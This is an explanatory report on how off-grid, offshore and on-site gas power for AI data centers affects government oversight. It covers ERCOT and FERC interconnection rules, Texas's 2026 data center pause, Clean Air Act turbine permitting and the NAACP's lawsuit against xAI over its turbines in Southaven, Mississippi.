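# Off-grid power for offshore and remote data centers, and what it does to government oversight

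## Power, data centers and the levers a state can hold

In early December 2026, a 170-foot steel vessel called Ocean-3 reached Everett, Washington, its last stop before the open Pacific, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*. The vessel belongs to Panthalassa, an Oregon startup. It generates electricity from waves, uses it to run AI chips on board and sends the results to land by satellite. It has no anchor and no cable to shore.

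Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story, says that doing without a tether "avoids permitting". The Jerusalem Post, retelling the story a day later, says the vessel needs no permits at all. Neither outlet cites a law or an official, so the claim is best read as part of the sales pitch. Clay Dumas, a Panthalassa investor, made that pitch openly when he told the Journal that growth was no longer limited by land, the permitting office or the interconnection queue (the line of projects waiting to join the electric grid), only by the size of the factory.

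Epoch AI's *Data centers* defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings with a common owner or operator and hardware specialized for AI. Most get their electricity from a public grid, which brings them into contact with utilities and regulators. Some developers now plan to do without a grid connection. They would burn gas in their own turbines on land, and they propose barges, wind platforms, wave-powered vessels and, later, floating nuclear reactors at sea. Large data centers are among the few places where a government could hope to observe or restrain AI development, so changing how they get power may change what governments can do about them.

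### Kilowatts, megawatts and gigawatts

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. An electric kettle draws one to three kilowatts (thousand watts). Ocean-3 generates about 30 kilowatts. Its planned successor, Ocean-4, would generate about 200, which the Journal compares to the needs of a small neighborhood.

The Singapore shipbuilder Seatrium has designed a moored barge with six 5-megawatt computing modules, for a total of 30 megawatts, the trade magazine Offshore reported in July 2026. The largest AI sites have just reached a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists a campus that Amazon and Anthropic share in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. All the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, have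 about 120 gigawatts of capacity, according to International Energy Agency figures in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) estimates that 10 gigawatts would run about 51,000 server racks, each holding 72 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, or about 3.7 million chips in total. That is about 2.7 kilowatts per chip, including the power used by the rest of the facility. At that rate, Ocean-3 could run about 11 chips and Ocean-4 about one rack.

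Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity because some hardware does more computing per watt. In Epoch AI's ranking, Colossus 2, the Memphis-area site of Elon Musk's AI company, has about 9% less power than New Carlisle. But Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which also uses Epoch AI's data, lists it with about a third more computing capacity.

Some of the electricity never reaches a chip. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the power of the whole facility divided by the power of its computing equipment:

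PUE = total facility power ÷ IT power

A data center that used all its power for IT equipment would have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.0. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else when it has no better evidence. New Carlisle's IT equipment draws 1,037 megawatts, so at a PUE of 1.2 the campus would need about 1,240 megawatts in total.

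Cooling accounts for much of the difference, and developers at sea promote cold water as a large advantage. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*, a company page, gives a modeled PUE of about 1.1 for floating platforms. Tomorrow's World Today's *UK Proposes Building the First Offshore Data Center* repeats a figure below 1.08 for a wind platform by Aikido Technologies. Both are designers' figures for structures that have not yet operated commercially. Even if they hold, the gain is modest. From a 100-megawatt supply, a site with a PUE of 1.2 can give its chips 83 megawatts, and a site at 1.08 can give them 93. The Scottish developer Mocean Energy describes a larger gap, saying that cooling can take up to 35% of a land site's energy, against about 5% at sea. But a 35% share implies a PUE above 1.5, which is worse than either of Epoch AI's assumptions for land.

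### Training and inference

Developers use data centers for two kinds of work, and the difference matters for what a small site at sea could do.

To train a model, chips process a large batch of text, calculate how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), adjust them and begin the next batch. When thousands of chips share a batch, they have to combine their results before any of them can continue, so companies have put the chips close together, with very fast links between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of computing power, describes the resulting single large data center as an attractive lever for governing AI because there is one conspicuous place to look.

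The chips used in a training run don't have to share a site. Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber. Each batch would take just under five seconds, and the sites would have a quarter of a second to exchange results. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, that would require six petabits per second between neighboring sites, or 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The network would still add less than 1% to the construction cost. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single campuses anyway, because long links add points of failure and each extra site needs its own permits.

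Distance is a smaller obstacle than the lack of fiber. In one second, an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the adjustments for a model of only about 560 million parameters, a tiny model by current standards. A vessel with only a satellite link could not take part in a training run of the kind Epoch AI describes.

Researchers have found ways to train models with less communication between sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site processes as many as 500 batches before it exchanges results, which slightly lowers the model's quality. Even so, the largest models trained over the internet by December 2025 had used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading ones, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The computation used by such projects was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold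 for the leading models. Epoch AI still thought these projects were unlikely to catch up this decade because they would struggle to gather enough chips.

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. Any machine with a copy of the model can answer a request, and the answer is usually a short text that a satellite link can easily carry. Panthalassa says its vessels will run inference, and Mocean designed its units mainly for it too.

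The largest models have needed tightly linked clusters for inference as well as training, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, so a vessel with a handful of chips may be limited to smaller models. Part of training also now consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model produces many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. Prime Intellect, a company that specializes in distributed training, used more than 800 scattered machines in this way for its INTELLECT-2 model. A fleet that only ran inference could therefore, in principle, contribute to a training run elsewhere.

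### Three ways to supply a site

A **grid-connected** data center buys its electricity from the public network and keeps generators for emergencies. A site with **behind-the-meter** generation has its own power plant on the customer's side of the utility meter, and may also stay connected to the grid and draw on either source. An **off-grid** or islanded site has no electrical connection to the public grid.

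If a utility disconnects a data center that depends on the grid, the chips stop when the backup fuel runs out. A site with enough generation behind the meter can keep running, but loses the grid as a reserve. An islanded site has no utility connection to cut. News coverage often obscures these differences by calling any site with its own turbines "off-grid".

A site can also move from one arrangement to another. The first stage of Colossus, the Memphis data center that preceded Colossus 2, ran on off-grid power. By October 2025, Epoch AI reported, it was taking grid electricity at off-peak times and using its own generation at peak times. Starting off-grid is faster, since requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid were taking over 55 months to process. Developers generally treated off-grid power as a stopgap until the grid connection arrived. A year ago, Epoch AI knew of no planned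 AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, because a gigawatt of gas generation needs a large pipeline. A site that has left the electric grid may therefore still depend on a gas network, which has its own owner and regulators.

### Remote land and open water

Offshore data centers are not always off-grid. Kshetri's *AI Companies Look to the Ocean* describes Microsoft's experimental data center on the seabed off Orkney, which had a cable to shore. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines wants to moor a data center ship in port and power it from either land or a second vessel. Conversely, a gas-powered data center in a desert can be entirely off-grid and still be on land within a county.

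A data center on land, however remote, is inside one state's territory, where the ordinary law of property, construction and pollution applies and officials can drive to the site. The Stratos project in Box Elder County, Utah, would use up to 9 gigawatts, more than all of Utah uses now. Kiplinger reports that local opposition and lawsuits have delayed its start.

At sea, a state's power over a structure depends on where the structure is. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the water into zones measured in nautical miles (1.85 kilometers each). In the territorial sea, up to 12 miles from the coast, the coastal state is sovereign, much as it is on land. From there out to 200 miles from the coast, it can claim an exclusive economic zone, or EEZ, where it has a specific set of rights, including the right to produce energy from water, currents and wind. The waters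 beyond are the high seas, which belong to no state. A vessel there is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it.

The current proposals differ in where they would operate. DeepGreen Holdings, which wants to put tidal-powered data centers on the seabed near the coasts of Maine and Alaska, has applied for federal permits to study the sites, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026). Aikido hopes to use areas that governments have already set aside for wind farms. Panthalassa will test its pilots off Oregon and Washington, but its chief executive, Garth Sheldon-Coulson, told Latitude Media that later fleets would operate mainly in the Southern Hemisphere, far offshore (*Are Thiel-funded floating data centers enough to make wave energy pencil?*, 2026). Not every developer at sea wants to get away from governments.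 Mocean's managing director, Cameron McNatt, promotes the machines as a way for a country to have its own computing infrastructure in its national waters.

### Four questions about any lever

A lever, in what follows, is a power by which a state can refuse, condition, observe or stop a data center's operation. States hold many such powers over power plants and buildings, and nearly all of them predate modern AI. Four questions help to tell what each is worth:

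1. Whose consent is needed?
2. Who can stop the supply, and how fast?
3. What does the authority learn?
4. May it lawfully act for reasons to do with AI?

Developers complain most about the state's power to withhold consent, but they can sometimes seek consent from another authority instead. When Memphis residents resisted gas turbines for Colossus 2, xAI moved the power generation elsewhere, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* (2025). An authority has less power than its statute suggests if a developer it refuses can take the project to a neighboring jurisdiction.

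Cutting off a data center's energy supply differs from refusing to provide it at the outset, and much of the value of a cutoff depends on its speed. A utility can open a breaker in seconds, but if a supplier of reactor fuel withholds the next delivery, the reactor may keep running for years. Waves have no supplier, so stopping Ocean-3 requires persuading or compelling its operator, or reaching the vessel.

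Information about data centers can be useful even to an authority that can't refuse them anything. Epoch AI estimates their power from satellite images, company statements and permit documents, and about 80% of its figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has more difficulty finding sites below 100 megawatts. Without permit documents, it would have to rely more on satellite images. Either way, the estimates show how large a site is but not whether its chips are training one model or serving a thousand customers.

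The easiest question to overlook is whether a state can lawfully use a lever for the reason it has in mind. In an American county, for example, a developer can't lawfully build a data center without an ordinary building permit. Inspectors can halt construction if it departs from the approved plans, though they have much less leverage once the building is finished and in use. The plans show the floor area, electrical equipment and cooling, which may be enough to estimate the number of chips. But the official's job is to check the plans against the building code. If they comply, she generally has to issue the permit, even if she believes the tenant is about to train a dangerous model. A court would probably set aside a refusal based on that belief.

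Such a permitting power can still affect AI by delaying a project, as opponents of Stratos have done by other local means, and by creating a public record. But it doesn't let anyone decide which models a company may train, or on what conditions. A legislature could add those questions to the grounds for deciding an existing permit. Until it does, the number of permits a data center needs will overstate how much control a government has over AI.

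Two larger questions remain. The first is which of these powers depend on the grid connection, and which survive without it because they attach to the land, the fuel, the vessel or the company. The second is whether nuclear power might restore a chokepoint, a step in the supply with so few providers that whoever controls it can deny it to others, at sites that no longer depend on a utility. Atomarine proposes barges of 75 to 100 megawatts, with gas turbines alongside at first and marine reactors later. A reactor needs a license and enriched uranium, which few companies in the world can supply. Its fuel may also come under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the accounting and inspections meant to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Whether a government could lawfully use such a chokepoint for reasons to do with AI is a separate question, as it is with the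 building permit.

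## What a grid connection lets regulators do

A developer who wants grid power for a large data center has to apply for it, and over the following months or years gives the utility a fairly complete account of the project. Texas is a good example because its rules are new and public, and because its governor tried in 2026 to use them to hold back data centers as a class.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state under the supervision of the Public Utility Commission of Texas. Suppose a developer wants 300 megawatts from that grid for an AI data center.

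### From application to switch-on

The developer applies through the local utility that owns the wires. Texas treats a customer of 75 megawatts or more as a large load, a threshold set by Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), a 2025 state law, according to the Compute Law Blog. To enter ERCOT's current round of studies, called Batch Zero, most large loads had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A 300-megawatt load would have to post $15 million at that rate.

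The developer must also show that it controls the site through a deed, a lease or an option to buy. ERCOT's August presentation to the commission (ERCOT, 2026) lists further requirements that depend on how far the project has advanced. These include signed statements about equipment with long delivery times, construction contracts and the customer who will use the power. ERCOT may check the statements against purchase orders, ownership documents and the customer's contract, so it can learn who the tenant is before the building exists. ERCOT removes a project from the round if a statement proves materially false or the developer doesn't answer questions in time, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

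Developers must also disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. Kern (2026) suggests in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that duplicate requests help explain why ERCOT's queue has reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand its grid has ever met.

Engineers then study whether the grid can carry the load. They need to know how much power the data center will draw and how it will behave, because a site that suddenly stops drawing power can disturb the voltage for everyone nearby. The developer therefore supplies a computer model of its equipment. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% acceptable at the first attempt. A developer that doesn't fix a faulty model within 24 days loses its place.

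ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also asks for the type of load and the site's coordinates on a technical survey form (ERCOT, 2025). A separate list of load types (ERCOT, 2025) has one entry for AI data centers and others for cloud computing, crypto mining and financial processing. ERCOT can therefore know which customers describe themselves as AI sites, but it treats the answers as confidential, and customers only choose a category from a list.

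Until this year, ERCOT studied projects one at a time. It now studies them in batches, divides the available capacity among the projects in each batch and identifies the new transmission lines the batch needs (ERCOT, 2026, June news release). The developer may get less than its 300 megawatts, or get them later than it wanted.

Under SB 6, applicants pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, such as larger power lines. Utilities worry about a "no-show", a data center that never arrives after other customers have helped pay for its substation. Elsewhere in the country, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) wants large customers to guarantee a minimum payment and back it with credit, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026).

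The contract sets the terms of operation. In the regions it regulates, FERC has told transmission owners to require hourly demand forecasts, live metering and equipment to disconnect the customer remotely, all at the customer's expense. A utility can tell from the metering when the chips are busy. An engineer might recognize the stop-and-start rhythm of a large training run, but couldn't tell from the meter what the model was for or what it could do.

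ERCOT has one more chance to refuse a large load when the building is ready, because the load needs its approval to switch on. After that, ERCOT's main tool is curtailment, an order to use less electricity or none. According to Kern, SB 6 makes applicants accept being cut off in a grid emergency. ERCOT also has a separate route for customers who agree to reduce their use whenever local lines are overloaded. Curtailment is the closest thing to an off switch for a running data center, but a grid shortage triggers it, and a site with enough generators of its own can keep computing throughout.

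### Washington and the states

Outside Texas, the federal and state governments share these decisions. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, while the states regulate retail sales, local distribution and the siting of power plants. Wilson and Li (2026) explain in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that data centers, like refineries, have long counted as retail customers, so the states have mainly overseen them. Texas is largely an exception because ERCOT's grid has few links to neighboring grids, which leaves FERC little authority over it.

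Data centers built beside power plants strained this division of labor. In 2024, Talen Energy sold Amazon a campus next to its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant connects to the grid run by PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, which serves 13 states and the District of Columbia. A revised connection agreement would have let the plant supply the campus with 480 megawatts instead of 300, but FERC rejected it that November. Opponents claimed the arrangement could shift as much as $140 million a year onto other customers (Mondaq, 2026). PJM's independent market monitor called it an "illusion" that a load at a nuclear plant could be fully isolated from the grid.

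FERC changed course in December 2025, voting 5-0 to order PJM to offer services designed for loads that sit beside a generator. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt customer with 900 megawatts of generation next door. The customer can choose to buy only 100 megawatts of firm service from the grid, and PJM plans for no more than that. In return, the customer installs controls that keep it from drawing more. It still pays toward the services that keep the grid stable, in proportion to its full 1,000 megawatts.

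In June 2026, FERC also accepted a 50-megawatt limit on the load that a customer can offset with its own generation at one location when PJM calculates its transmission charges. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) describes exceptions for existing contracts and for some plants that supply both heat and power. A site with behind-the-meter generation thus remains a customer subject to federal rules and bills as long as it stays connected to the grid, which gives some developers a reason to go without a connection.

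In October 2025, the Energy Department proposed that FERC adopt federal rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission system, according to FERC's page on the proposal. State regulators objected that the rules would take over part of their job. On June 18, 2026, FERC took a narrower approach, issuing separate orders to the six regional operators it regulates instead of a general rule. Those operators' territories cover nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand, and each operator must justify its rules for large loads or propose better ones. FERC also raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and declined to claim any new authority over connecting customers. Wilson and Li think this caution will make the orders easier to defend in court.

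PJM's capacity auction in July, in which generators commit to be available in a future year, ended 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM said it needed (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, 2026). PJM proposed that big new users should either secure additional generation or be the first to lose power in an emergency. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

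PJM did get its Large Load Registry, a database where utilities must report customers with very high demand at a single site. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that noncritical data centers should lose power before ordinary customers, but said state regulators had to make that rule.

In November, five of the six operators filed proposals in response to the June orders (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM now wants to study new loads and new generators together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

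The October decision suggests that Washington would struggle to restrain AI through the grid. PJM had an ordinary reliability problem and sorted customers by their size and whether they brought their own generation, but FERC still thought the plan went too far. A federal curtailment rule that singled out companies for the models they train would presumably face stronger objections of the same kind. The states have more room to act, but their utility commissions also work under statutes about rates and reliability.

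### Governor Abbott's pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center seeking an ERCOT connection before any could go ahead. Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, water and power use, on-site generation and owners, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT stopped approving large data centers and crypto mines to switch on, though it could still approve other kinds of customers of the same size. Seventeen projects, with a combined peak demand of 6,608 megawatts, were waiting only for this approval.

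For most of the other projects, the pause changed less than Abbott's announcement implied. According to a KUT News story published by KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), it mainly reordered steps that ERCOT already planned. ERCOT had meant to verify applications while it studied them and now had to verify them first. Its target date for the study results remained April 2027. In early September, ERCOT (2026) notified utilities which projects it had provisionally included in the batch.

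The pause also had large gaps. ERCOT couldn't stop the more than 150 proposed data centers between 25 and 75 megawatts, because the local utility decides when to connect those. Sites with their own power plants and no need for an ERCOT connection were exempt as well. KUT gave the example of a gas plant that Chevron plans to build in West Texas solely for a Microsoft data center.

Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised her own moratorium. The hold on grid approvals seems to have continued after the election, since ERCOT had said the hold would last until the verification was complete, and it was still finishing the audit on December 3. ERCOT was due to report on December 10, a week before the commission was to discuss the findings, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

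The audit's survey had more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects answered. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers, and only six agreed. ERCOT's staff suspected that developers didn't want to reveal their exact locations, so they offered to ask for the county instead of the coordinates. Publication remains optional, and the state won't name the projects that decline.

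### Does this give governments leverage over AI?

None of these American rules regulates what a data center computes, so a developer that passed the Texas audit could train any model it liked. Abbott was concerned about the grid, water and the neighbors, and his directive treated AI, cloud storage and crypto mining alike. FERC's orders deal with cost and reliability.

British Columbia has gone further, though with cryptocurrency mining rather than AI models. In December 2022, the Canadian province ordered its public utility, BC Hydro, to suspend new connections for crypto mining to keep the electricity for other users. A provincial court upheld the order in 2024. So a government can turn a customer away because of the kind of computing it does, at least where it owns the utility and has an energy reason. But crypto mining is a broad category and usually runs on specialized machines, whereas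 a dangerous AI training run might use the same chips, in the same building, as a harmless one. To tell the two runs apart, a utility would need information about the model that no connection study collects.

A slow grid connection queue could give a government time to write AI safety rules, even if nobody intends the delay as AI policy. A company that needs several hundred megawatts at one site can't easily make up for a missing connection by renting small data centers around the country. But the queue delays projects regardless of their risk. A cloud provider storing hospital records waits in the same line as a developer of frontier models, and the developer can't shorten its wait by accepting a safety inspection, because the utility has no authority to offer that deal.

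The case for disclosure seems stronger. ERCOT's files contain the location, owner, expected demand and likely switch-on date of hundreds of data centers, most of them unbuilt. PJM's registry will hold some of this information for its region. An agency that wanted to know where the next large training runs could take place would do well to start with these records. It would need a legal right to see the confidential parts, and it would have to find out elsewhere which chips the buildings contained, though it would know from the records whom to ask.

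### Leaving the queue

The delay and the disclosure apply only to developers who want a grid connection. A site that ERCOT calls "truly islanded" generally falls outside ERCOT's interconnection process, though it may still have to register with the Public Utility Commission. The day after Abbott's order, lawyers were telling developers in a hurry to consider alternatives that didn't involve ERCOT.

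Some legislators want to make that exit easier. New Hampshire's House Bill 672, a 2025 law, exempts electricity suppliers that stay off the grid from regulation as public utilities. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the DATA Act, which would exempt fully isolated power systems serving large customers from federal electricity regulation. Supporters of such laws see little reason for utility rules where no other customer shares the wires. They have a fair point about cost and reliability, which the rules were written to address. But the exemptions also end the government's access to the information it gets through those rules, without anyone having to decide whether it wants that information for other purposes.

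It is hard to estimate how much capacity has already gone off-grid. A grid operator's queue omits developers that never apply, and it is a poor measure of what the rest will build. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas commission, has said that much of the load in the queue won't materialize. Any estimate of the off-grid share of planned capacity therefore depends on a very uncertain total. Kern argues that the projects actually being built in Texas tend to have their own power and a committed customer, but he supports this with a few examples, including the Chevron plant, rather than a count.

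Abbott seems to have noticed the gap. On September 21, he told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data center projects until ERCOT had finished its review. A gas plant needs an air permit whether or not it connects to the grid, so this order could reach some of the sites that the August pause had missed. But within days, the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centers, according to a report by two advocacy groups that Kern cites. The agency later said that it had suspended the permits issued despite the order, and it shut down its automated filing system so that staff would review applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

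The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information. ERCOT's report on its findings was not due for more than three weeks. The first data center permit after the freeze appears to have been an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX project at Starbase, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

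## On-site gas turbines and the air permits they need

Abbott's September order reached for air permits because an off-grid data center on land usually burns gas.

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. It can run at any hour, and the smaller models, some adapted from jet engines, arrive on trailers. A developer facing years in a grid queue can get a few dozen of them in months. Larger turbines are scarce, and The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some of them at more than five years. The trailer-mounted units are "simple-cycle", meaning their exhaust heat escapes up the stack. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam and gets more electricity from the same gas, but it takes longer to build.

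The flame in a gas turbine is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog and fine particles. Turbines also emit carbon monoxide and some formaldehyde, a carcinogen. NOx emissions are often enough to trigger the main federal construction permit. Carbon dioxide is the largest emission by far, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it can't trigger that permit by itself.

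### The emissions of a 100-megawatt plant

Take a simple-cycle plant of 100 megawatts that burns 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour and has 25 parts per million (ppm) of NOx in its exhaust. At full power it burns 1,000 million Btu an hour. By the standard conversion for natural gas, which assumes exhaust with 15% oxygen, 25 ppm is about 0.092 pounds of NOx per million Btu. Over a year of 8,760 hours, with 2,000 pounds to the short ton, that gives:

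1,000 × 0.092 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 403 short tons

The operator can remove about nine-tenths of this with selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia into the exhaust so that a catalyst can turn the NOx into nitrogen and water. The plant would then emit about 40 tons.

Under the Clean Air Act, a plant like this is a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. That threshold applies where the air meets federal standards, but it can be as low as 10 tons in the smoggiest areas. Regulators assume that the turbines run at full capacity all year unless the operator accepts a binding limit. On that assumption, the plant would far exceed the 250-ton threshold unless it used a catalyst, which would bring its emissions well below 250 tons.

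The developer could also skip the catalyst and agree to run the turbines for no more than about 62% of the year. That might suit a site that expects a grid connection and will keep its turbines for backup, but an off-grid data center needs power at all hours. With either the catalyst or the limit on hours, the developer avoids the full review of a major source, which the law gives the agency up to a year to finish once it has a complete application.

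### The 2026 turbine standards

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also limits what individual turbines may emit. In January 2026, it tightened some of these limits for turbines whose construction began after December 13, 2024. The table shows the limits from the EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) and how they apply to the 100-megawatt example. The sizes in megawatts are based on the same fuel use.

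| New gas turbine | NOx limit | 100 megawatts for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Over about 85 MW, heavily used | 5 ppm | about 80 tons |
| About 5 to 85 MW, heavily used | 15 ppm | about 240 tons |
| Up to about 5 MW | 25 ppm | about 400 tons |
| Temporary, up to about 85 MW | 25 ppm | about 400 tons |

Only the first row requires a catalyst. A developer who builds the plant from four 25-megawatt turbines can meet the federal limit without one and stay just under 250 tons, but with almost no margin for start-ups. In 2024 the EPA proposed much wider use of catalysts, which its *Stationary Gas and Combustion Turbines* called "cost-reasonable and widely used." The final rule is stricter than the 2006 standards for heavily used turbines but weaker than the proposal. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* criticizes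 this retreat from the proposal.

A turbine in the new temporary category can stay on site for up to 24 months with much less monitoring. If it stays longer, it loses temporary status for its whole time on site, and the operator can't restart the 24-month limit by replacing it with another temporary unit. The EPA (2026) also exempted certain sources from operating permits.

A change the EPA announced in September 2025 could matter more to a regulator hoping to delay a project. The EPA said developers could start building the parts of a site that emit nothing before they had an air permit, and that it would write this into its regulations. A data hall could then be built before the agency decided whether to permit the turbines, which would make a refusal more expensive for everyone and probably less likely.

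### How a developer gets a permit

State agencies handle most air permitting. Each state writes a plan for meeting the federal air standards, and once the EPA approves the plan, both the state and the federal government can enforce it.

The developer of a major source must apply for a permit before construction and show by computer modeling that the plant won't cause local air pollution to exceed a federal standard. The agency sets an emissions limit in the permit based on what the best available control technology could achieve at that plant. It must also publish the application and take public comments. Smaller plants usually go through a simpler state process. Mississippi requires a construction permit for nearly every new stationary source, with exemptions such as recreational heaters, restaurant equipment and "mobile sources".

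A plant that could emit 100 tons a year generally also needs a federal operating permit. The permit gathers the plant's air rules into one public document and requires monitoring and regular reports. The operator must renew it every five years.

If neither the state nor the EPA enforces these rules, private citizens can sue. They must give 60 days' notice for some violations, but not when someone builds a major source without a permit. A court can order the plant to stop and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI.

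### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

From mid-2024, xAI ran trailer-mounted turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis without air permits. The county health department treated them as temporary, then permitted 15 turbines in July 2025.

By then xAI was planning the power supply for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI vice president Brent Mayo emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality on July 25, 2025, and four days later the agency told him the turbines wouldn't need permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

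The first three turbines were on site by August 1. Emails attached to the complaint show that xAI's consultant told the agency in August to expect 16 turbines, and that the planned number rose to 18 by September 10 and 27 in December. The 27 turbines would have a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, which could power about 183,000 chips at Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7 kilowatts per chip.

The NAACP alleges that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the threshold. That figure is plausible, since the calculation above gives about 2,000 tons for 495 megawatts at 25 ppm. Fourteen of the smaller units have catalysts, and if those removed nine-tenths of their NOx, the total would be about 1,300 tons.

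In March 2026, Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines for the site (Stribling, 2026, *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*). Most of the public had opposed them, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The NAACP appealed, arguing that the board should have required xAI to secure pollution cuts elsewhere because the region already fails the federal smog standard. The permit covered only the future plant, so the trailer-mounted turbines were still running without one.

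The NAACP sued over the trailer-mounted turbines on April 14 and asked in May for an order to shut them down. Its lawyers argued that the federal turbine standards cover any turbine that doesn't propel itself while working, even one on a vehicle, and that anything under those standards is a stationary source. They said each machine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). xAI replied that the turbines were mobile under Mississippi's rules, and that an abrupt loss of power would largely stop its chatbot, Grok (MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026)).

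On June 15, the federal government asked the court to end the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) claimed that the government has a right to dismiss a citizen suit that conflicts with federal enforcement policy, and argued that the court couldn't review the government's reasons. The motion gave some reasons anyway, and a Pentagon official declared that Grok was one of only three leading AI models suitable for critical work on Secret and Top-Secret networks.

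The EPA's view of the turbines is less clear. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the EPA ruled in January that such turbines need permits. The EPA's fact sheet partly supports this, since it treats temporary turbines as a kind of stationary turbine. But it also exempts portable turbines from the new standards if the EPA regulates them as nonroad engines, as it does construction machinery.

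Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but couldn't end it. By October 24 the Justice Department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own motion, finding that the turbines were not mobile sources and that the state's letter didn't bind the court. The state agency said Brown's order didn't bind it because it wasn't a party to the case (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). By November 30 the federal government had asked for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

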